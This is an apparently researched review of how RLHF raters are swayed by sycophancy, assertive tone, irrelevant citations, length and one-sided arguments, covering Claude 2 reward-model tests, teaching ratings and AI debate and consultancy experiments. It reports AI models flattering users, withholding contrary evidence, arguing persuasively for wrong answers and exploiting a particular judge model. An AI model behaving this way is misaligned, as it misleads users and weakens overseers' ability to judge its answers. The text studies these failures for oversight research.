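The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Adding an explanation therefore made a large difference, even though both corrections were true.

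Crowdworkers compared only the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers. Five of them judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the users who had stated the misconception, so flattery can't explain the result. The result shows that non-experts sometimes can't tell a good case for a falsehood from a good case for the truth. This problem gets worse when someone argues at length for a wrong answer.

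A further test measured how much this matters when a reward model picks the answers. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that Claude 2's reward model picked were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful answer but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

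Training on the reward model may not always make sycophancy worse. In the team's other tests, picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to give warmer feedback on writing the user claimed to like. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

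In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from versions that had only been pretrained, and present in every version that had been trained further. But further training includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so this result alone doesn't show that training on approval is the cause.

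Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive the answers. The objection has some force against the HH-RLHF analysis, which shows that agreement with the user was associated with raters' approval but doesn't show why. Raters may have enjoyed being agreed with, shared the user's mistake, or thought it more polite not to argue.

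### Citations as apparent evidence

In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations counted almost as much as ones that supported their claims. The researchers had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 in users' votes, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.273. These are correlations, and a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true, but users were rewarding citations that only looked like evidence.

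*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment, which gives better evidence of cause than observational data. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how far they trusted the answers. The researchers attached zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search on the answer, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when the links were random, although participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

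Participants used the mouse to check a citation on only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Their trust was lower when they did check, perhaps because people check answers they already doubt. The experiment measured trust, not correctness, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers people trusted because of the citations. But it suggests that a model could gain approval by adding links without making its answers more reliable.

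### When style is part of quality

Most of these features arguably belong in a good answer. Headings help people find what they need. A longer answer may include the reasoning that lets them check it, and a confident answer is easier to act on than one with a hedge in every sentence. The cautious instruction in the tone experiment also produced far more refusals, which don't help people with reasonable requests. If so, a leaderboard that removes the whole effect of length also removes credit for the ways longer answers are better.

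Raters are often right to reward style, and a rater who can't check an answer can reasonably rely on features that usually go with correctness. But training rewards the features themselves, so a model can learn to sound certain or add citations without becoming more accurate. Those features then become a less reliable sign of correctness. Answers can also be rated equally good while sounding less confident. Hosking and colleagues found that at the same quality rating, Cohere's Command 52B scored lower for assertiveness than Meta's Llama 2.

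A rater's preference for an answer is legitimate if it survives learning whether the answer is correct, and exploitable otherwise. Suppose raters judge assertive and hedged answers, then judge them again after learning which are correct. If they no longer approve of an assertive answer once they know it is wrong, their original preference was exploitable.

| | Approval before: assertive | Approval before: hedged | Approval after: assertive | Approval after: hedged |
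|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 70% | 40% | 5% | 5% |

Among wrong answers, an assertive tone adds 30 points of approval before raters know the truth and none afterward. The extra approval depended entirely on raters mistaking wrong answers for correct ones, and training could exploit that mistake. Among correct answers, an assertive tone adds 15 points before raters know the truth and 5 afterward. The remaining 5 points reflect a real preference for confident writing. The other 10 came from raters who doubted correct answers because they were hedged, and a model trained on the initial ratings would learn to hedge less whether or not it was right.

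None of the studies above showed raters the gold label and then asked them to rate the answers again. The comparison between crowdworkers and researchers comes closest, but it involved different people. Raters in such a test may simply defer to the label, so the label has to be sound and raters should be able to see the reasons for it. For citations, they should be told whether the linked page supports the claim. Even after seeing the label, someone who wants comfort may still prefer a reassuring falsehood. That is a genuine preference, and developers have to decide whether they want the model to satisfy it.

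Some questions have no gold label, such as how offensive an answer is. For these, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose testing whether raters are consistent. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the rater sees the question again later, in different words or in a different order. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was systematic, so more ratings of the same kind would not cancel it out. But a rater who always believes the more confident answer would pass every consistency test, so these tests cannot replace showing raters the gold label where one exists.

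## Style and substance when people judge people

Two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways, so votes on them rarely show whether a confident tone or extra length wins approval by itself. Researchers who study lectures and peer reviews have more control because they can change the delivery and keep the content the same, or test students and compare their scores with their opinion of the teaching. They began doing so decades before anyone trained a language model on ratings.

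### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested whether an impressive lecturer could make experienced students feel they had learned from a talk with no meaningful content (hypothesis as summarised in Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). They introduced an actor as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The actor knew nothing about the subject, according to the magazine Significance. His lecture was an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion (Armstrong, 1980). The three audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and administrators. They rated the lecture clear and stimulating on a questionnaire, and none realised it was nonsense.

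The study had no control group in which the same actor gave a talk with real content or a dull speaker gave the nonsense, so the ratings could reflect the actor's manner, his false credentials or politeness to a guest. People can also find a talk stimulating without believing they learned much from it. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and rejected the claim that the lecture had misled its audience into thinking they had learned something.

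Ware and Reed Williams later varied content and expressiveness separately. According to the abstract quoted by Discover, 207 students watched a lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test. Students who saw an expressive lecturer gave higher ratings and also scored higher on the test, so the lecturer had earned at least part of the higher rating. Students who saw a lecture with more content also scored higher, but their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was flat.

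### Student ratings and what students learn

Many universities use student ratings to decide promotions, on the assumption that students learn more from highly rated teachers. That assumption is hard to check where students choose their own teachers, because the better students may choose the better ones. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided the problem with data on 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses. They concentrated on introductory calculus, where every professor used the same syllabus and exams. The professors marked the exams jointly, so nobody could raise their own students' grades by marking generously.

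Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on students' results in introductory calculus and in the later courses that require it. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), but those whose students did well in the later courses tended to get lower ones (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

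The ratings did track results on the calculus exams, but those results predicted lasting learning no better than the ratings did. Professors' effects on calculus results and on later results had a rank correlation of −0.68, though a direct estimate of how the two effects vary together was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that ratings failed to identify the professors who taught lasting knowledge than that students rated those professors lower for it. In an earlier version that covered all subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement.

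The best-known evidence in favour of ratings comes from Cohen (1981), who combined 68 studies of courses taught in several sections. Each study compared the sections' average ratings with their average scores on a common measure of learning, usually an exam. Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies inflated this figure. A study of five sections needs a very high correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results. One such study reported a correlation of about 0.9.

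Uttl and colleagues assembled their own set of 97 studies. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.23, and it fell to 0.12 after they corrected for the excess of high correlations in small studies (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). In the 34 studies that also adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07). They conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. But in their reanalysis of Cohen's data, a correlation of 0.27 between overall ratings of instructors and learning remained after the same correction.

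Even perfect judges of teaching would produce low correlations in such studies, because most of the variation in a section's average score has other causes. With the variances Carrell and West estimate for introductory calculus, a rating that measured each professor's effect exactly would correlate at only about 0.21 with the average exam score of a 20-student section. A correlation of 0.12 is more than half of that maximum, though teachers may matter more in other courses, which would raise the maximum. An estimate near zero is low even by this standard.

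Students may misjudge their own learning because they mistake ease for progress. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard into groups for two class meetings. Each student attended one polished lecture, in which the instructor solved sample problems, and one class in which students tried the problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. The handouts and solutions were the same in both formats, and each instructor taught both ways. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the course materials.

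The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra effort, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly. Students can also confuse following a smooth explanation with being able to solve the problem themselves.

In a similar randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students instead felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students with at least one degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, though the difference in subject could also explain the result. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports survey results closer to Harvard's.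 In classes with little group work, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Students were not randomly assigned to these classes.

### Peer reviews with nothing added but words

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran an experiment on review length with people who had reviewed papers, or supervised reviewers, for NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers padded ten reviews by repeating section headings as introductory sentences, copying the summary into other sections and pasting in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 evaluators saw either the original or the padded version of one review, together with the paper.

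On a seven-point scale, the original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. If one evaluator of each version is picked at random, the padded version gets the higher score 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Padding raised coverage scores most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but it also raised scores for how well the reviewer understood the paper, by 0.25. Evaluators who had supervised reviewers also favoured the padded reviews, by 0.39 points overall.

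The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research, and nothing depended on their scores. They might take more care if the scores affected someone's career. They also had not reviewed these papers, so they knew them less well than the original reviewers did. But they were experts in the field and had the paper in front of them, advantages that many people who rate a model's answers lack.

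Longer reviews are often better, so it makes some sense to use length as a guide. *On the peer review reports (2023)* analysed about 85,000 reports and found that papers with longer reports tended to receive more citations later. The padding worked because careful reviews are normally longer. Evaluators can also recognise substance to some extent. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which reviewers assessed a made-up manuscript with known flaws. Editors who rated the reviews tended to give higher scores to reviewers who had reported more of the flaws.

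Agreement had a larger effect than length. Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores that papers' authors gave to favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same paper. They matched 418 pairs of reviews that were similar in length and had received similar scores from people other than the authors. The authors scored reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than those recommending rejection. This resembles the preference for agreement in ratings of chatbots' answers, but here the authors were rating assessments of their own work.

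### Paying for one task out of two

When rewards depend on a judgment, errors in that judgment affect how people work. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem, in which an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They showed that rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others, even when the measurements are perfectly accurate.

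Suppose a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week drilling students for an exam and $t_2$ hours explaining ideas they will need later. The school can measure only the effect of the drill, and it pays a bonus of $w$ for each hour's worth. Without a bonus, the teacher would spend ten hours on each task out of interest and habit. Departing from that routine has a personal cost:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1-10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(t_2-10)^2 + c\,(t_1-10)(t_2-10)$$

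The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the tasks compete for the teacher's time and energy. The teacher chooses the hours that make $w t_1 - C$ as large as possible:

$$t_1 = 10 + \frac{w}{1-c^2}, \qquad t_2 = 10 - \frac{c\,w}{1-c^2}$$

The table uses $c = 0.5$ and assumes that an hour of explanation helps students three times as much as an hour of drill.

| Bonus | Hours of drill | Hours of explanation | Value to students |
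|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 38 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 36 |

The bonus makes the teacher work longer and raises exam results, but students are worse off. Every extra hour of drill removes half an hour of explanation, which is worth one and a half hours of drill. In general, if $v_1$ is the value of an hour of drill and $v_2$ the value of an hour of explanation, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

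$$w^* = \frac{v_1 - c\,v_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-c^2)}$$

Here $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of luck in the exam results. The bonus should be smaller when there is more luck. But if $v_1$ is less than $c\,v_2$, as in the example, the school does better with a fixed salary than with any bonus, even if luck has no effect on the results. If drill instead made explanation easier ($c$ below zero), a bonus for drill would increase both.

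Carrell and West describe a similar choice at the Air Force Academy, where professors saw the exam in advance and had to divide their time between material that raised scores and material with lasting value. They don't test the model, because they compare professors with one another rather than the same professors under stronger and weaker incentives. They also present teaching to the exam as only one possible explanation for their results.

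### From lecturers to language models

These findings about raters probably apply to language models too, because someone who takes length as a sign of care, or ease as a sign of learning, can make the same mistake whether a person or a model wrote the text. The experiment by Ware and Williams also suggests that if training makes nearly every answer expressive, raters may become less sensitive to differences in content, and further ratings would then do little to improve the content.

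The multitask result partly applies to models. The probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs must add up to one, so making one kind of answer more likely makes others less likely, much as spending more hours on one task leaves a teacher fewer for the rest. The penalty for moving away from the starting model acts like the effort it takes the teacher to change routine, and weakening it is like raising the bonus. Developers who know that ratings miss something important therefore have a reason to train less hard on them.

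The comparison is weakest in how performers respond. An actor can fool an audience once, but a professor has colleagues who will later teach the same students and notice what they don't know. Professional norms can also make a reviewer ashamed to pad a review, even one who realises that padding impresses people. The usual RLHF objective has no term for either restraint. A developer may lose users who discover errors, but that affects training only if the developer changes the reward or the data.

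People also get few chances to learn what pleases their raters. Professors in the Air Force data taught about seven sections each on average, and an end-of-course rating doesn't tell them which habit earned it. Training, by contrast, makes very many small adjustments to a model, all towards the same reward. If padding won 64% of comparisons between a model's answers, as it did for peer reviews, training would multiply the likelihood of a padded answer relative to the original by about 300, according to the calculation applied earlier to agreement with the user.

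Developers have one advantage over universities. They can return to a saved copy of the starting model, change what they reward and train again, whereas a university can't undo what a professor has learned from years of ratings.

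## Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

A rater who ignores tone, length and citations can still approve a wrong answer if the argument for it is persuasive and nobody presents the other side. Researchers study this problem with consultancy, an experiment in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept that answer.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In both, a non-expert hears from a single source that knows more than they do and may be unreliable. Consultancy is harsher because the consultant deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time. A model trained on ratings may be right far more often, and it can mislead without intending to.

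Their judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. For each question, the judge saw a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The consultant had read the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. The judge asked questions, received a small penalty for each extra round, and then stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared this with debate, in which two advisers who have both read the story argue for opposite answers. Both formats had the same total limits on text and quotations per round.

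Even when quotations are certified, a consultant can choose which passages to show. If the judge asks whether anything in the story counts against the consultant's answer, a consultant with the wrong answer can withhold the passage and say no, just as one with the right answer would. The reply therefore doesn't help the judge decide. Someone rating a model's answer on an unfamiliar subject has the same difficulty. If the answer mentions no objections, there may be none, or the model may have left them out.

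### Human and AI consultants

The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, but the judges were always people. The table gives the share of sessions in which judges chose the right answer.

| Advisers | Debate | Consultancy | Consultant had the right answer | Consultant had the wrong answer |
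|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% is an estimate that assumes equal numbers of right and wrong consultants.)

Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges were also overconfident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who immediately called the two answers equally likely would score −1. After about four rounds with a human consultant, judges averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of that. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always claimed to be 74% sure would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty.

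With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges either caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie or got it to make a good case for the other side. When GPT-4 had the right answer, neither happened, and judges stayed doubtful. With only 76 sessions, the gap amounts to about five judgments and could be due to chance. The contrast with human consultants is better supported, since GPT-4 misled judges in only 13% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong answer.

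Raters caught most of GPT-4's false arguments largely because the model was weak at arguing for falsehoods. Better models may not share this weakness, so a developer who tested raters only on GPT-4 could overestimate how well they would catch false arguments from those models. Michael and colleagues add that the weakness may partly be a side effect of training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest. Training on approval also tends to reduce this weakness, because it favours whichever wrong answers raters believe.

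AI consultants misled people much more often in a later experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about 121 COVID-19 claims. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim before and after three rounds with the consultant.

GPT-4o consultants raised the share of judges who agreed with them from 62% to 84% when arguing for the right verdict, and from 39% to 63% when arguing for the wrong one. They therefore moved people about as far from the truth as towards it. Only 49% of judges who started with the right verdict still held it after the consultant argued against it. These judges already had opinions about the subject, unlike people asked about an unfamiliar story, so the difference from GPT-4's results may not be due to the model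 alone.

### Optimising advisers for approval

Let $h$ be the share of right consultants that judges believe and $d$ the share of wrong ones, which is the false positive rate. If half the consultants are right, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{h+d}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-d}{2}$$

The win rate is how often judges side with the consultant. Let $h$ be the share of consultants arguing for the right answer whom judges believe, and $d$ the share of those arguing for the wrong answer whom judges believe. Selecting consultants for approval increases $h+d$, but accuracy depends on $h-d$. Suppose consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, and $h$ is 90% and $d$ is 30% at first, so judges are right 80% of the time. If optimisation raises $h$ to 95% and $d$ to 55%, the win rate rises from 60% to 75%, and accuracy falls to 70%. If consultants always win, accuracy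 is 50%.

The example also shows why wrong consultants may gain more. Judges already believe most of the right ones, so right consultants have less room to improve. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this pattern with language models as both advisers and judges. They used similar questions about stories and restricted the judge's reading in the same way. To make a consultant more persuasive, they generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model, which also hadn't seen the story, rated most likely to convince the judge. This uses no gold labels, so it resembles selecting a model's answers on approval.

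As consultants persuaded judges more often, the judges became less accurate, because consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers, and that optimisation lets them find deceptive approaches they would not otherwise use. With strongly optimised consultants, the highest accuracy for a model judge was 54%, compared with 48% for a judge without a consultant.

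Part of this decline may be due to the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. They therefore trained a judge on human verdicts to make it less inclined to agree. They then trained the advisers, versions of the open model Llama 3 8B, to win that judge's approval, whereas Khan and colleagues had only selected among arguments from existing models.

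Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%, with no clear trend in the judge's accuracy, which averaged 68%. If accuracy stayed at 68%, the formula implies that the false positive rate rose from 18% to 32%. Accuracy would have stayed level because the judge also believed more consultants who were right.

After training, the consultant used 70% fewer quoted words, though that trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Its new habits also worked less well on another judge. Across stages of training, the correlation between win rates with the trained judge and win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.51 for consultants, compared with 0.98 for debaters. Much of what the consultant learned therefore seems to have exploited one particular judge model, as a policy can exploit a reward model, so these results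 don't show how training would affect a human judge.

Khan and colleagues offer limited evidence about people. In a smaller experiment, consultants using weaker models misled human judges less than GPT-4-Turbo had. But the two experiments used different questions, and the researchers did not test people with the full range of optimised consultants.

### Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

Political persuasion experiments are much larger, but they measure changes in opinion. A political opinion usually has no gold label, though researchers can check the factual claims a model makes to support it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade about 77,000 people in the UK on 707 issues. They measured how far people's agreement with a political statement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with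 people who had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search checked more than 466,000 claims, and its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset.

One of their methods closely resembles RLHF. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. They also tried fine-tuning models to imitate the most persuasive conversations. The table shows the results of both methods for open models and compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently.

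| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off because the researchers controlled what changed, though it reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy differed much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not publish how it trained them, so the drop may be unrelated to persuasion.

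Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. The researchers also estimated that with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Models persuaded people by making many claims, and the methods that increased the number of claims also tended to increase the share that were wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the team told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of including more information, though models that make more claims may also differ in other ways.

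Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team restricted it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters the team had coached disappeared.

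Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims contributed as much as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

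If raters respond to claims in this way, training on their approval would reward a model for adding claims, with no extra reward for checking them. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That decline limits the harm to public opinion but doesn't help a developer much, because raters normally judge an answer right after reading it.

The trade-off can be avoided. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average across the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, and the researchers don't think it contradicts the earlier finding. But it suggests that developers can train a model to be both informative and accurate, even if listeners' reactions alone would not teach it to be accurate.

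### What an opponent can expose

In a debate, the opponent often most wants to quote the passage that a consultant would leave out. This gives the judge a way to tell whether contradicting evidence was withheld or doesn't exist. If a well-informed opponent who is motivated to find a contradiction can't produce one, there probably isn't one.

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' main experiment were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% after a debate. In a separate test on fewer questions, judges without an adviser were right 60% of the time. Model judges became more accurate as debaters were optimised to be more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants were. Only one debater can win, so the gain in accuracy means that the added skill helped the debater with the right answer more. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against each other, judges also became more accurate,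 by 4 percentage points.

Debate also helped on the COVID-19 claims. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate but fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct verdict in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Judges with sceptical views were 69% accurate after a debate and 64% accurate after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

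Rebuttal may matter less than these results suggest. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments to their model judge:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both sides' cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. The judge did as well on single-round debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, as on longer ones. Small models may be poor at rebuttal, or the judge may have ignored it. Either way, ordinary RLHF comparisons should provide some of the same benefit when a rater sees two answers that disagree and each gives its reasons, but not when both answers leave out the same fact, which is quite likely if they come from the same model.

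An opponent also has to find the decisive evidence and use it well. Two of the teams read the sessions in which human judges chose wrongly, then classified the causes. A mistake could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of the judge's mistake | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
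|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from the wrong consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Adviser with the right answer used evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Advisers didn't answer each other's arguments | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |

Most mistakes in consultancy happened because advisers hid evidence, which better advisers could do more effectively. In debate, most mistakes came from weak arguments for the right answer, which better advisers might strengthen. This fits how accuracy changed as advisers became more persuasive, but it doesn't guarantee that debate will keep improving, because better debaters would also argue better for wrong answers. Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% of mistakes in either format to rhetoric and style.

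In a quarter of the debates Michael and colleagues examined in which the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. They suggest requiring at least one more round. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

### Where debate depends on the setting

Much of the judges' accuracy in the story experiments came from checked quotations. Khan and colleagues tested model judges with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, and adding the advisers' arguments made them less accurate. They were least accurate with arguments alone because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. If the software didn't check quotations, an adviser could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge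 who hadn't read the original would have no way to tell.

A judge can check a quotation without any expertise, but checking a step in a medical argument or a claim about how a large program behaves is much harder. Even a genuine quotation from a scientific paper can mislead someone who doesn't know the field. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need evidence suited to each subject, such as simulations or experimental data.

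In these experiments, the advisers had read the story and the judge had not, but a judge who was shown the right passage could usually understand it. On average, human debates revealed only 3.5% of the text. If an adviser's advantage is better reasoning rather than access to the text, a few quotations may not settle the question. The COVID-19 experiment shows that debate can help with real claims, but its advisers also had relevant sources to cite.

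Other experiments have found no benefit from debate. According to Michael and colleagues, earlier work by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer the same kind of question. Those judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have relied less on the debaters. The debaters also had less opportunity to challenge each other. Arnesen and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped on reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce the result on other kinds of tasks.

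A false argument can also survive because nobody can find the faulty step. Michael and colleagues recount that Barnes and Christiano saw this in 2020, when people debated physics questions. One debater would build a long argument from many parts. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say where the mistake was. To the judge, the argument looked much like a long, complicated one that was sound. Michael and colleagues didn't find this a significant problem in their own debates, where, unlike in the earlier ones, debaters could quote the story as evidence and judges could ask questions.

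Every question in these experiments also came with one right answer and one wrong one, but in training, both of a model's candidate answers may be wrong. A debate might then reveal which is worse, but a judge who cannot reject both will still reward a wrong answer.

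## How time, expertise and assistance change what raters catch

Most people who rate a model's answers have no opponent to point out the flaws, as a debate judge does. To catch an error, they have to suspect that something is wrong, find the faulty claim or line of code, know enough to recognise the mistake, and finish checking before they run out of time. A rater who fails at any of these steps may approve the answer, and the developer can't tell from the approval which step failed.

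*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an error that is hard to catch without the right knowledge. A user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name. That works on ordinary tests, but the program also opens files in a folder called /safedir2, because their paths start the same way. A rater who doesn't know about this weakness could study the faulty line for an hour and still approve it, while one who thinks of such a folder can confirm the error in a minute.

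### How much difference time makes

Suppose a rater who hasn't yet noticed an error is equally likely to notice it in every minute of checking. The probability of catching it within $t$ minutes is then

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate per minute. The table compares an easy error ($\lambda = 0.5$, or two minutes to find on average) with a hard one ($\lambda = 0.02$, or 50 minutes). These rates are an illustration and don't come from any experiment.

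| | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy error caught | 39% | 78% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Hard error caught | 2% | 6% | 18% | 70% |

If a model makes easy and hard errors equally often, raters with three minutes approve 58% of its wrong answers, and raters with ten minutes approve 41%. Hard errors make up 81% of the approved mistakes after three minutes and 99% after ten. Extra time lowers the false positive rate, but training on approval is slow to remove the hard errors that raters still approve. A developer who tested raters only on easy errors would conclude that ten minutes is enough.

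The curve also assumes that every rater would recognise the error eventually. If only 30% of raters have the necessary knowledge, the chance that a randomly chosen rater catches the hard error within an hour is 21%, and more time can't raise it above 30%. A majority vote lowers the chance further when most raters lack the knowledge. With five raters drawn from this pool and unlimited time, a majority catches the error only 16% of the time. If 70% of raters have the knowledge, voting helps, raising the chance from 70% for a single rater with unlimited time to 84% for a majority of five.

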